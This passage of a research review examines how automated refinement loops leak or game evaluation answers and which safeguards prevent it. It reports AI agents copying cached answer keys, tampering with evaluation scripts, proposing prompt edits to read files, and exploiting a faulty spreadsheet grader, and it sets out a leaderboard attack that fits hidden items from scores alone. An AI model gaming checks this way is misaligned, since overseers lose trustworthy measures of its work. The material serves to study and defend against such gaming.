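This illustrates the fourth premise. The scores with cached answers did not show that the agent was good at checking policy placement and poor at spotting misclassified scope. A badly written case in the contract suite exposed the copying, because its expected answer flagged an ordinary full stop as a fatal violation. No honest reading of the contract would produce that answer, but the agents with access to the cached files gave it.

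The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. Each figure comes from a single run, and agents in the clean runs lacked tools that may have had legitimate uses. In four cases, an agent without tools kept trying to call them until it ran out of time, which would lower the clean scores.

Also, the agent under evaluation read the answers, not the refiner. But a refiner can lead the agent to the answers by changing its instructions. In later runs, automatic checks rejected three proposed prompt changes that told the agent to read files or run commands. In his other paper, Wahi notes that treating such a change as a short text edit would be misleading if its main effect is to expose an answer key.

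### Would separate questions be enough?

Ordinary supervised learning trains a model on thousands of questions with their answers, then tests it on different ones, and nobody considers this cheating. One could argue that hiding answers from the refiner is likewise unnecessary as long as the final test uses other questions.

This objection is largely right. The deep-research refiner wrote training answers throughout the prompt, yet 500 questions on other topics still measured the gain soundly. Separate questions can also show when a rising score no longer reflects improvement. Light, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Shockingly Simple Self-Retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, trained a small model on 767 software problems and tested it on 500 others. Under standard reinforcement learning, the reward on the training problems kept rising between the 40th and the 90th update, but the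 success rate on the other problems fell from 48.0% to 46.0%. This drop of only ten problems may be chance, but the training reward clearly no longer predicted any improvement.

The fourth premise therefore applies only to questions whose answers the refiner has read. The argument supports withholding only the answers to questions used to choose which version to keep or to calculate the reported score.

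Withholding more than this rule requires still has practical advantages. Splitting the questions leaves fewer for refinement, and many projects have few to begin with. Wahi doesn't use a holdout for his smaller suites. His usual holdout has four to eight cases, so a single case moves the result by 12 to 25 percentage points. Withholding the key uses up no questions. It rules out direct copying, but it doesn't protect against luck or repeated use of the same questions.

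A separate test also reveals the problem only after the search is over. If copied answers raise the score during refinement, the loop will keep building on them and use the compute to produce a lookup table.

Finally, it's hard to be sure that training and test questions are separate, because two differently worded questions about the same news article may depend on the same fact. Lumer and colleagues prevented this overlap by assigning whole topics to either training or testing. That would be harder for a company whose contracts all come from the same few templates.

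### Answers can also teach

Withholding the answer key might handicap a refiner, just as never seeing a worked solution would handicap a student. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is the classic example of using known answers to train a language model. The model answers questions with step-by-step explanations, and the researchers train it on the explanations that lead to the right answer.

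But the model learns nothing from a question it always gets wrong, so Zelikman and colleagues add a step called rationalisation. For each failed question, they tell the model the correct answer and ask for reasoning that leads to it. In one example, the question is where you put your grapes just before checking out, and the hint is that the answer is "grocery cart". The model writes that the answer should be a place for groceries before checkout, and that a grocery cart fits best. The researchers then delete the hint and train the model as if it had found the reasoning by itself.

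With this method, a model with 6 billion parameters got 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned model 30 times its size. The test questions were different from the training questions, so the model had learned something that carried over to new questions.

Recent work on distillation gives more reason to doubt the value of answers. In on-policy self-distillation, a student model writes a solution, and at every word a teacher assigns probabilities to the possible next words. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The teacher is a copy of the student that is also given privileged information, usually a worked solution.

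Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, tested what giving the teacher the solution adds, using three sizes of the open model Qwen3 on competition mathematics. On problems that the model had failed in all 12 screening attempts, the teachers' success rates rose from 0–3% without the solution to 41–64% with it. However, a third of the confirmed improvements closely reproduced the solution the teacher had been given. Even with the solution, the teachers flagged at most 25.5% of the passages that contained a mistake.

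The students gained little from any of this. In the set-up with the largest gains, students did better when their teacher saw only the problem than when it also saw the solution. The difference was 15.2 percentage points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 8.6 for the 8-billion-parameter model, but within the margin of error for the smallest model. These gains seem to have come from the teacher using a long-reasoning mode that the students answered without. When Qiu and Agarwal tested the students in that mode, the differences were small and mixed.

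The form of the help matters too. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of this research, describe a comparison by Yu and colleagues in which a stronger model taught a weaker one. The students' scores on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, were:

| What the teacher had | Student's score |
|---|---|
| The final answer | 59.5 |
| No extra information | 63.0 |
| Hints for each step, without the working | 71.3 |

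One explanation is that a teacher with access to the answer doesn't need to explore alternatives, so it gives low probabilities to words like "wait" and "maybe". The student then learns to stop exploring alternatives, although it still needs to. *Is More Privileged Information Better?* (2026) adds that a full solution mixes useful mathematical relations with one particular answer, order of steps and wording.

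A model can also learn from failure without seeing the answer. Light and colleagues had their model attempt a software task, read the test feedback and write an account of what had happened, then trained it only on that account. The original model had failed all 64 attempts at one task from the mathematics library SymPy. After 40 rounds of training on that task alone, it succeeded 1.75% of the time. That rate is tiny, but rationalisation is evidently not the only way to start improving on a task the model has repeatedly failed.

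All of these experiments change a model's weights, and the results may differ for a refiner that writes prompts. If they carry over, withholding the final answers hurts performance less than one might expect, as long as the refiner still gets useful comments on the agent's steps.

For some tasks, though, the refiner needs the labels. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a system that refines a judge model's rubric and deliberately bases its reflection on correct labels, because a model that grades itself can get worse. This is reasonable because the rubric is meant to make the judge agree with those labels. The results then need to be checked on other cases. When Wahi tuned a judge of code quality on 15 software directories, it matched the reference ratings for 80% of them. On the full set of 54, the same prompt matched 51.9%.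 If the full set includes those 15, the prompt matched only about 41% of the other 39. Part of the drop may be due to the reference ratings themselves, which came from people for the 15 directories and from a model for the rest.

### Withholding the questions and withholding the measure

Hiding the questions and answers does not protect against a refiner that learns to game the judge if the same judge also grades the hidden questions.

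A simple sum separates the two problems:

training score − true quality = (training score − holdout score) + (holdout score − true quality)

New questions reveal the first difference on the right. Only a different measure of quality can reveal the second.

The preamble of approved terms in Wahi's compliance prompts is a clear example, because it should raise the judge's scores as much on new clauses as on those used in refinement. Suppose the judge passes 80% of the explanations for training clauses and 78% for new ones, while lawyers find only 30% acceptable. The 2-point gap between training and holdout scores looks excellent, but the holdout score is 48 points higher than the lawyers' acceptance rate.

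Such a difference isn't always due to gaming. As Wahi points out, a judge that gives every answer the same number of extra points still ranks them correctly, so it can't distort the search. He suggests comparing the difference after refinement with the difference at the start. If the judge originally passed 25% of the explanations and the lawyers accepted 30%, the difference has gone from −5 to +48 points, and none of the increase in the judge's score reflects better explanations.

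A developer withholds the measure by grading the final agent with something that played no part in refinement. For the preamble, that was the agent's precision in finding faults. GUARD does this for the whole loop, since refinement works towards the model-written checklists and the official evaluators grade only the result. Withholding the measure also limits what the loop itself can guarantee. Zhang and colleagues prove that accepted changes do not lower the self-review score on the tasks used in that round, but if the reviewer overlooks a fault, the loop can keep making it worse without violating the guarantee.

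If developers withhold a measure, an agent may neglect whatever the visible score leaves out, as happened on SpecBench's database task. Developers can reduce this risk by stating every requirement in the task description and withholding only how they will check each one.

Many projects have the resources to check only a small sample of the judge's decisions against a person's. In the study by Lumer and colleagues, one of the researchers labelled 48 pairs of claims and citations without seeing the judge's decisions. The judge agreed with the researcher in 80% of the pairs compared on whether the cited page supported the claim. Seven of the judge's nine errors were on the lenient side, mostly because it accepted pages that were close to the topic but did not support the claim. A refiner could exploit that leniency on new topics as easily as on old ones.

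A wrong answer key causes problems whether or not the refiner can see it. The refiner that deleted the tax rules from a contract prompt would not have needed to read the faulty key, because the verdict "wrong" was enough to lead to the deletion.

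## How are evaluator and refining agent kept apart?

Telling a refiner not to read the answer key is unreliable if the key is in a folder it can open. In Wahi's early runs, agents copied expected answers from cached files that were never meant for them. A refiner that can't read the key may still be able to rewrite the program that computes the score, so developers have to control access to both.

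### Locking the evaluator and hiding the test data

*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) tested the two protections separately and together. In its benchmark, an agent tries to improve a machine learning program. The agent works in a folder containing a training script, an evaluation script and the data, including the test data. The three tasks are predicting credit risk, classifying small images and judging the sentiment of sentences.

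Each episode starts with a fresh copy of the folder. The agent proposes edits, and the system applies them, runs the training and evaluation scripts, and logs which files they open. It then compares the score the evaluation script reports with a reference score. The agent can cheat by editing the evaluation script (evaluator tampering) or by making the training script read the test data (leakage).

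With the "locked" evaluator, the agent can still edit the script, but the system takes the score from a clean copy kept outside the folder, so the edits have no effect. To prevent leakage, the system blocks any attempt to open the test files during training.

Atinafu and Cohen first ran a scripted attacker that tried both cheats. It ran for 120 episodes under each access regime with each of two language models, and the results were the same for both models:

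| Access regime | Tampering succeeds | Leakage succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 100% | 100% |
| Evaluator locked | 0% | 100% |
| Test files denied during training | 100% | 0% |
| Both protections | 0% | 0% |

A script that makes the same moves every time will produce rates of either 0% or 100%, so the 120 repetitions add little. But the table shows that the protections are independent, so locking the evaluator does not defend against leakage.

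Two unscripted agents were also tested, with instructions to improve the score and no suggestion that they should cheat. Each ran for 120 episodes per regime and model. The agents tried to change the evaluation in half of the episodes, and the logs recorded no attempts at leakage. In each regime with an unlocked evaluator, half of the episodes ended with a compromised score, often well above the true one. No episode did when the evaluator was locked, but the design guarantees this by replacing the reported score with the trusted one.

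The 50% rate may reflect the choice of agents more than how often an agent tampers. Atinafu and Cohen don't give separate figures for the two agents, but if one always tampered and the other never did, the combined rate would be exactly 50%. If each episode were instead a coin toss, 240 episodes would split exactly in half only about 5% of the time, and both models would do so about 0.3% of the time. The published 0.5 may be rounded, so this isn't proof. The two models have the same rate despite differing greatly in size, which also suggests that the way the agents were built determined the result.

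Both models, TinyLlama with 1.1 billion parameters and Qwen1.5 with 7 billion, also date from 2024 and are very small by current standards. The absence of leakage attempts is therefore weak evidence about stronger agents, especially since Wahi's agents did look for answers. The logging can also miss files that a script opens through a separate process.

A mismatch between the reported and reference scores does not prove cheating. In control runs where the agent changed nothing, the two scores disagreed in 7 of 120 unprotected episodes with TinyLlama and 4 of 120 with Qwen. Atinafu and Cohen therefore treat a mismatch as inconclusive unless the script's fingerprint or the file log shows interference, and this rule produced no false alarms.

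Locking the evaluator increased median running time by about 25–31% with the unscripted agents. Denying access to the test files alone added little time. In the control runs, the two protections together added only about 2%. Atinafu and Cohen attribute the difference to the unscripted agents' extra evaluation runs, each of which needs trusted checks.

### PROCTOR: separate roles for proposing, checking and applying

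Wahi's PROCTOR, the system behind the contract reviews, divides the refiner's work among four components, all built on the same family of language models. Suppose the contract agent keeps missing price changes that appear only in amendments. A round of refinement would go as follows:

1. The orchestrator runs the agent on the training cases. It is the only component with tools, and the only one that can change the agent's prompt.
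2. The critic reads the prompt and the failed cases, and explains that the agent stops after the main text. It may not suggest new wording.
3. The optimiser turns the explanation into a small edit. It can't run tests or apply the edit.
4. The orchestrator checks the edit mechanically. The edit may add one example and normally change two instructions. It may not tell the agent to read files or run commands, and the prompt must still ask for output in the agreed format.
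5. The auditor, which Wahi calls the Teacher, judges whether the new rule is general, concise and workable.
6. The orchestrator applies the edit, reruns the training cases and restores the old prompt if the pass rate has dropped.

With S for the current prompt, p for the edit and R for the training pass rate, the rule is:

apply p only if the mechanical checks and the auditor both accept it
keep p only if R(S with p) ≥ R(S)

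The auditor can't reverse a mechanical rejection. Wahi treats its verdict as advice because the auditor is itself a language model, reading text written to get its approval. The optimiser gets up to three attempts and retains the auditor's objections between them. Wahi concedes that a third draft may be an improvement or may only be more likely to satisfy that auditor.

Over roughly 50 rounds on ten test suites, PROCTOR recorded 13 rejections or reversals:

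| Reason | Number |
|---|---|
| The pass rate fell after the edit | 6 |
| The edit told the agent to read files or run commands | 3 |
| The edit added too many examples | 2 |
| A placeholder replaced the scoring rubric | 1 |
| The agent passed a case that no honest agent could pass | 1 |

All six edits in the first row had passed the mechanical checks and the auditor's review. One of them cut a suite's pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. Rerunning the cases was therefore the most productive check, but it could catch only damage that lowered the training score.

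The total of 13 probably overstates how much the automatic checks achieved. Both rejections for too many examples occurred because Wahi's instructions to the optimiser allowed three added examples, while Wahi's check allowed only one. A person, not an automatic check, found the placeholder rubric.

The checks take little compute. In the one run with full records, the critic, optimiser and auditor together used about 15,000 tokens, compared with about 45 million for running the test suite.

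### PROCTOR's holdout

At the start of a run, the orchestrator sets aside about a fifth of the cases as a holdout and keeps the same split throughout. The critic, optimiser and auditor never receive these cases, and the orchestrator extracts only their overall pass rate. The other components may read the training material, so PROCTOR withholds the answer key only for the holdout. To limit copying, the auditor looks for runs of ten or more words taken from a training case, and any new example must use invented names and details.

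Wahi's best result came on the largest suite, where the pass rate rose about equally on the 81 training cases and the 19 held-out ones. The held-out gain of two cases is weak evidence, though Wahi found that rerunning an unchanged suite usually moved the result by one case at most. None of the safeguards intervened in this run, because the first draft passed every check. The result therefore suggests that the edit was good, but it doesn't show that the safeguards improved it.

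Seven of the ten suites have fewer than 20 cases and no holdout. Where the holdout has four to eight cases, Wahi calls it "a smoke alarm rather than a measurement", but it can easily miss serious damage. If an edit lowers the agent's true pass rate from 80% to 60%, and the results before and after are independent, an eight-case holdout would show no drop about 27% of the time, and a four-case holdout about 40% of the time.

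### Cases that nobody can pass

PROCTOR also plants cases with official answers that no honest analysis could produce. The idea came from the faulty full-stop case that had exposed the copying of cached answers. If a suite contains such a case, a score of 100% triggers an audit before anyone trusts the result.

A planted case lets developers detect copying without knowing how the answers leaked, as long as the agent copies the answer to that case. A scan for instructions to read files detects only the wording on its list.

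Monitoring the planted case directly is better than waiting for a perfect total score. An agent that copied a random 30% of its answers would rarely score 100%, but it would pass a single planted case 30% of the time. With three planted cases, the chance of catching it rises to 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. An agent that recognised the planted cases could fail them on purpose, though Wahi hasn't observed this.

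An honest agent fails a planted case every time, so if a refinement loop has one among its training cases, the critic will keep diagnosing the failure, and the optimiser might then write a rule about full stops. The simplest solution is to filter planted cases out of everything the critic reads.

### AIDE²: public scores inside, private scores outside

AIDE², the SpecBench team's self-rewriting research agent, separates two scores rather than two kinds of file access. An inner agent works on tasks such as training a model or improving a scheduling algorithm, within a fixed dollar budget. It gets a public score for each solution it tries and chooses one to submit. The system scores that submission on private data, and an outer loop uses the private scores to decide which version of the inner agent to keep.

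Srikanth and colleagues describe the two loops in nearly the same terms. Let a be an inner agent, xᵢ its i-th solution to a task, and T the number of tasks:

xᵢ = a(earlier solutions, their public scores)
g(a) = (1/T) × [private score on task 1 + … + private score on task T]
aₖ = outer agent(earlier agents, their grades g)
agent kept after step k = the one with the highest g so far

The first line describes the search for solutions. The second gives each agent a private grade, averaged over the solutions it submitted. In the third, a separate outer agent reads the earlier agents and their grades and rewrites the code of the best one.

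The loop accepted seven of the main run's 99 rewrites, and the best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. The agent that the company's engineers built scored 0.749 on the same measure. In two further runs, the loop accepted two and four rewrites.

About a quarter of the graded rewrites that the loop rejected in the three runs had beaten the current agent on the public score. A loop that selected on that score could have adopted many of them. Some may have been real improvements that received a low private grade by chance, but the two scores often rank the two agents differently.

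Srikanth and colleagues then tested the final agent on four benchmarks that had played no part in the run:

| Benchmark | Initial agent | Final agent | Engineers' agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1,536 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench (machine learning competitions) | 0.678 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench (research code) | 15.0% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

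The final agent clearly beat the initial one on all four. Its lead over the engineers' agent is convincing on ALE-Bench but within the margin of error on FML-Bench. The weather result comes from a single task with three runs, but it is still useful evidence because nothing like weather forecasting was among the tasks the loop used for selection.

The fall in reward hacking from 55% to 32% is a drop from 21 cases to 12, in 38 tests of graphics-processor kernels inside larger training programs. A kernel counted as a hack if it was more than 2% faster in isolation but lost over half of that speed-up, or crashed, during training. The loop never selected for this behaviour directly. One possible cause is that the final agent, whenever it asks a model to write code, adds a fixed instruction that private data will determine the score and that general solutions are better. Srikanth and colleagues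 don't know which of the accepted rewrites caused the drop.

### Why the outer loop still optimises the private grade

The private grade, g, is hidden only from the inner agent. The outer agent reads it after every step, and the loop keeps the version with the highest grade. The outer loop therefore uses g as the inner loop uses the public score.

*Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (2026) states the general rule that once held-out results guide a revision, they are part of the feedback, and the revised version needs a fresh holdout. Srikanth and colleagues accept this, so they base their claim about new tasks on the four outside benchmarks.

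Selection alone can explain some of the rise in the grade. If random variation in g had a standard deviation of 0.01, the best of 100 equally good agents would score about 0.025 above their true average, a third of the reported rise of 0.075. The actual noise may be smaller or larger. The grade is also an imperfect guide to performance on outside benchmarks, since the version from step 47 did slightly better than the final one on MLE-Bench and WeatherBench 2.

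The separation was also incomplete. The final agent includes a patch to a held-out scoring script that had marked every test case in a task as failed whenever one failed. Srikanth and colleagues describe the patch as a repair, and the bug was real. But an agent that can repair the scoring script can also change it in its own favour. In Atinafu and Cohen's benchmark, an edit like this would count as attempted evaluator tampering. The patch may also have raised the private grade without making the agent better at its tasks.

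One solution is to use separate data for the final choice. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent built at Meta whose labelled data is split into three parts. The agent trains on 80%, another 10% supplies the scores that guide its search, and the last 10% determines which solution to submit. The agent never gets the labels for the two smaller parts, and scoring runs in a separate container. *EvoPolicyGym* applies a similar rule to programs that control simulated environments, with 16 hidden cases for choosing a program and 32 others for the reported score.

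AIRA2 gives up a fifth of its training data, while competing agents can use all of theirs. After 24 hours, it still did better than 81.5% of entrants on average in a set of machine learning competitions, compared with 72.7% for the strongest rival agent. After 72 hours, its average rose to 83.1%. The split may not explain all of this gain, because AIRA2 also had other improvements, such as eight processors working in parallel. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude from their tests that the "overfitting" in earlier systems came from noisy evaluation rather than memorised data. If so, much of the split's benefit may come from scoring every candidate on the same data in the same way.

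Another solution is to keep the held-out scores out of the loop. Yu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement*, use about half of their tasks for refinement and the rest only for reporting. In one text-classification experiment, they refined a single harness for three models. The average score rose by 6.6 points on the tasks used for refinement and by 2.0 on the others. Selecting on all the tasks would have left no way to measure that difference.

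Many studies have no such reserve. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) criticises earlier work for using the same benchmarks for feedback and for the final results.

### What each design withholds, and what it costs

| Design | What it withholds | From whom | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardHackingAgents, both protections | Control over the score, and test data during training | The agent editing the program | About 25–31% more running time with unscripted agents |
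| PROCTOR | Held-out cases, tools and the power to apply edits | The critic, optimiser and auditor | Fewer cases for refinement, and a full rerun after each edit |
| AIDE² | Private scores | The inner agent, but not the outer loop | A full set of tasks for every candidate |
| AIRA2 | Labels for search and selection | The agents | 20% of the labelled data |

Atinafu and Cohen's protections are the easiest to add to an existing project, but they don't limit how often an agent can use the score. AIDE² protects against an agent that tunes its solutions to the public score, but it needs far more computing. Srikanth and colleagues lacked the budget for enough repetitions to settle whether the improved agent was also better at running the outer loop. PROCTOR's division of roles adds little overhead, but its holdout provides hardly any information when the suite is small.

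Some safeguards are simpler. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) puts the reference answers and grading tests into the agent's environment only after the agent has finished. *MELD* (2026), a system for automated research, runs its evaluators outside the agents' workspace and restores the scoring files before each validation. *SkillHEX* (2026), which refines written instructions for agents, limits the feedback from the official grader to pass or fail.

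Limiting feedback this far can make refinement less effective. Huang, Nama and Alzubi (2026), in *EvoSkill v2*, measured the loss with a system that writes instruction files for an agent that edits spreadsheets. The refiner never gets the validation or test tasks, but in one version it could read the expected answers to the training tasks. They tested the resulting instructions with 312 attempts at held-out tasks:

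| What the refiner got from the training tasks | Attempts passed |
|---|---|
| No refinement | 81 |
| Pass or fail only | 105 |
| Expected answers as well | 126 |

Withholding the training answers cut the gain almost in half, from 45 passes to 24, so the refiner evidently learned something from them that was useful for other tasks. However, a competing method, SkillOpt, did slightly better with pass-or-fail feedback (107) than with detailed feedback (102). Each figure comes from one refinement run, so small differences mean little.

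An earlier version of EvoSkill also exploited a faulty grader. A spreadsheet stores the last computed value next to each formula, and the grader compared these stored values with the expected ones without recalculating. The refiner wrote an instruction to repair the text of a formula but never to recalculate it. Hiding the held-out tasks could not have prevented this, since the same fault would have affected their scores. In the newer experiments, the grader recalculates every formula before comparing values.

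## How much does the score alone reveal?

A refiner that never reads the answer key can still learn about it from scores, because the evaluator uses the key to compute them. One score contains little information, but a loop that scores hundreds of candidates on the same hidden items, and uses each result to choose the next candidate, can fit those items without seeing any of the answers. The outer loop of AIDE² had this risk because it selected on private grades.

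### Climbing a leaderboard with random answers

Blum and Hardt's *The Ladder* (2015) studies the problem in machine learning competitions like those on Kaggle. Participants get the test questions without the answers, submit a sheet of answers, and see its score on a public leaderboard. They can then submit another sheet.

Suppose the leaderboard uses 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and a participant who knows nothing about the subject submits 100 sheets of random answers. The participant inverts every sheet that scores below half, so that one with 48% right becomes one with 52% right. The final sheet gives the majority answer of the 100 sheets to each question. Its score follows in four steps:

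1. A random sheet gets 500 answers right on average, with a standard deviation of about 15.8.
2. The typical distance from 500, in either direction, is about 12.6. After the inversions, the average sheet therefore has 51.3% right.
3. On any one question, an average of 51.3 of the 100 sheets are right, with a standard deviation of about 5.
4. The majority is right if more than 50 sheets are. The average lies a quarter of a standard deviation above 50, which gives a probability of about 60%.

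The final sheet scores about 60% on these questions, but the participant will still get 50% on new ones. With k sheets and n questions, the lead over 50% is roughly 0.32 × √(k/n) when k is much smaller than n, so quadrupling the number of sheets doubles the lead. With 1,000 sheets, the score is about 79%.

Blum and Hardt's version discards the low-scoring sheets instead of inverting them, and would score about 57% here. They simulated it with 12,000 labels, of which the leaderboard used 4,000. The leaderboard score kept improving, while performance on the other 8,000 stayed at chance.

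This attack needs only one bit of information per sheet: whether it scored above or below half. With exact scores, the participant can use a more direct method, changing one answer at a time and checking whether the total goes up or down. This reveals the whole key after about 1,000 submissions.

### Counting the bits

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how to limit the damage from any such strategy by counting the possible feedback. Suppose the refiner gets b bits in each of k rounds and learns nothing else about the hidden items.

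1. Each round has at most 2^b possible results, so k rounds have at most 2^(bk) possible feedback histories.
2. If we fix the refiner's random choices, each history leads to one final candidate. In principle, someone could list all 2^(bk) candidates before drawing the hidden items.
3. For any candidate on that list, Hoeffding's inequality gives a probability of at most 2e^(−2nε²) that its score on n random items differs from its true success rate by more than ε.
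4. The probability that this happens to at least one candidate is at most 2^(bk) times as large. Setting the result equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound.

ε = √[(bk ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / (2n)]

With probability at least 1 − δ, the final candidate's score is within ε of its true rate. For 50 rounds and δ = 0.05, the bound is:

| Feedback | 100 hidden items | 2,000 hidden items |
|---|---|---|
| None (one candidate, scored once) | 0.14 | 0.03 |
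| One bit per round | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| Exact score each round | No useful limit | 0.31 |

When each round reveals one bit about a 100-item test, a score of 80% is compatible with a true rate of 36%. Reducing that possible gap from 44 percentage points to 5 would take about 7,700 items. Reporting exact scores is much worse, because a score on 2,000 items can take 2,001 values, so each one can reveal about 11 bits.

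### How much do real refiners leak?

The bound describes the worst case, in which a refiner uses every bit to fit lucky items. The random-answer attack comes fairly close to it. Using 100 bits on 1,000 items, the attack overstates its score by 0.10, where the bound is 0.19.

Ordinary refiners probably stay much further below the bound. In the contract example, the best of twenty useless rewrites gained about 9 points through luck, whereas the bound for 20 one-bit rounds on 100 questions is 30 points. A competitor can choose each answer separately, but a refiner that never sees the hidden questions can only write general instructions. Many of its candidates behave alike, so their scores rise and fall together, and there are fewer chances of a lucky high score.

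A loop that rejects most proposals also uses less than one bit per proposal. Suppose a loop considers up to 50 proposals and stops after the fifth acceptance. There are about 2.4 million possible patterns of acceptance and rejection, which take about 21 bits to record rather than 50. On 2,000 items, this lowers the bound from 0.10 to 0.07.

Real competition data also looks better than the worst case. Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions from 200 teams in a Kaggle contest on photo quality. The public leaderboard used 3,600 items, and the final ranking used 8,400 private ones. The top 50 submissions did slightly worse on the public items than on the private ones, the opposite of what overfitting would produce, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

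This is only one contest, and its participants had little to gain from fooling the public leaderboard, because the private items decided the final ranking. Kaggle also limits how often people can submit. An automated loop may have neither a private final ranking nor a limit on submissions.

### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

Developers can reduce leakage by releasing less information. The reusable holdout of Dwork and colleagues, an algorithm called Thresholdout, compares each candidate's average score on the training set with its average on the holdout:

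- If the two are close, the algorithm returns the training score, so the refiner learns only that they agree.
- If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
- When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

Suppose a prompt scores 78% in training and 77% on the holdout. The refiner gets back 78%, the training score it already had. If the holdout score is 66% instead, the refiner gets a number near 66%, and the budget shrinks. The algorithm also adds noise to the threshold, so that no single hidden item has much effect on the answers.

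The developer can then run a number of queries that grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as few of them reveal overfitting. But the formal guarantee is of little use to a small project. With the constants in the paper's main theorem, keeping 50 answers within 10 points of the truth with 95% confidence takes about 1.3 million holdout items, even if the budget allows only one query that reveals overfitting. Fifty separate test sets of about 380 items each would give the same guarantee with 19,000 items in total. The constants are loose, so the method may work with far fewer items, but a developer who uses fewer is relying on experience rather than on the theorem.

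The Ladder, Blum and Hardt's solution, is simpler. It releases a new score only if the candidate beats the best released score by more than a fixed step, and rounds it to a multiple of that step. Otherwise it repeats the old one. With a step of 5 points, six contract prompts would get these results:

| Actual score | 61 | 63 | 66 | 64 | 67 | 71 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released score | 60 | 60 | 65 | 65 | 65 | 70 |

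Most rounds reveal only that the candidate wasn't clearly better. The score can rise by 5 points at most about 20 times, so Blum and Hardt's counting argument gives about 360 bits for 1,000 rounds, compared with nearly 10,000 for exact scores on 1,000 items. The resulting bound, 0.35 plus the size of the step, is still weak, but exact scores would give no useful bound.

A fixed step can also hide small improvements. Another version of the Ladder sets the step from the data and releases a score when the improvement exceeds one standard error. Blum and Hardt call this test "primarily heuristic", since repeated use of the same items violates its assumptions. In their experiments, the random-answer attack gained little from this version, even after they adapted the attack to the Ladder. On the photo contest, this version produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's.

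*Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) proves that adding randomness reduces the worst-case error from the order of 1/n^(1/3) to 1/n^0.4. For n = 10,000 items, ignoring constants and logarithms, the error falls from 0.046 to 0.025. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. A company that runs ten refinement loops against one holdout and combines the results would have much the same problem.

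Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, tested several release rules against an automated attacker that saw only scores. The attacker made 8,000 queries against 200 hidden items. The score was log-loss, which penalises a model for giving the right answer a low probability, with a cap of about 4.6 per item. The table shows how far the reused items overstated the attacker's improvement, compared with fresh ones:

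| What the evaluator released | Average overstatement | Runs above the limit of 1.64 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact score every time | 3.24 | 20 of 20 |
| Score on a fresh subsample each time | 1.37 | 0 of 20 |
| Ladder | 0.00 | 0 of 20 |
| Rounded score | 0.00 | 0 of 20 |
| One score at the end | 0.00 | 0 of 20 |

The limit comes from a theorem in the same paper. Scores can leak information even when the attacker stays below it, and fresh subsamples still allowed an overstatement of 1.37. The zeros are encouraging, but they come from one kind of attack, and the experiment did not measure how well an honest refiner would improve with so little feedback. Using more items also helped. With exact scores, the attacker always exceeded the limit at 800 items or fewer and never did at 3,200 or more.

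### The sealed-audit theorem

Mittal and Gupta's theorem concerns an agent whose reward is its improvement on a hidden set of items, which they call a sealed audit. If L(t) is the agent's average loss after step t, then

reward at step t = L(t − 1) − L(t)
total reward after T steps = L(0) − L(T)

The intermediate losses cancel when the rewards are added up. If the loss goes from 3.0 to 2.6, then 2.9, then 2.5, the rewards are +0.4, −0.3 and +0.4. Their sum is 0.5, the same as the overall improvement, so the agent can't collect more reward by getting worse and then recovering.

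A finite audit measures the loss imperfectly. Let Δ be the largest difference between measured and true loss for any model the agent could become. Only the first and last losses remain in the total, and each can be wrong by at most Δ, so

measured improvement ≤ true improvement + 2Δ

The result depends on several conditions, which Mittal and Gupta tested by removing them in small grid puzzles. The audit must stay the same throughout. When they scored an agent on training material it could select, its apparent progress was about 40 times its progress on the audit. The reward must count losses as well as gains. An agent that cycled between better and worse states earned 1.42 when only gains counted, although its actual change was −0.07.

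The agent must not be able to alter the audit or see any of it beyond the permitted scores. The range of models the agent can reach must also be small enough, relative to the audit, to keep Δ small. When Mittal and Gupta trained a model directly on 24 audit items, it appeared to improve by 2.39 but actually got worse by 1.50.

A refinement loop that reports its last score minus its first on a fixed test set already counts both gains and losses. Limiting the range of reachable agents is much harder, because a language model can write almost any prompt. For N possible models and losses between 0 and R, the paper gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

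Δ ≤ R × √[ln(2N/δ) / (2n)]

With R = 1 and N = 2^(bk), this is the bit-counting bound again. Mittal and Gupta call their result "horizon-free" because the number of steps does not appear in 2Δ. That is correct for a fixed range of models, but in a loop guided by scores, each round of feedback can add to N. The theorem therefore doesn't remove the problem with reusing hidden items, and it covers only what the audit measures.

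### Overfitting to 20 questions

Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, ran a loop that used the same 20 HotpotQA questions both to propose changes and to decide whether to keep them. The loop greedily accepted any update that raised the score, which was based on both the answer and the sentences cited as evidence. Averaged over five runs, the validation score rose by 24.44 points. On 100 test questions, the gain peaked at 5.06 points after the first round, and by round 10 the agent was 2.15 points below its starting score.

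The result is a good example of overfitting but not of leakage through scores alone, because the agent's memory could store questions with their verified answers. In one case, the memory stored a question about a Lady Gaga remix album with the answer "Bad Romance". The agent then got that question right, and the loop accepted the update.

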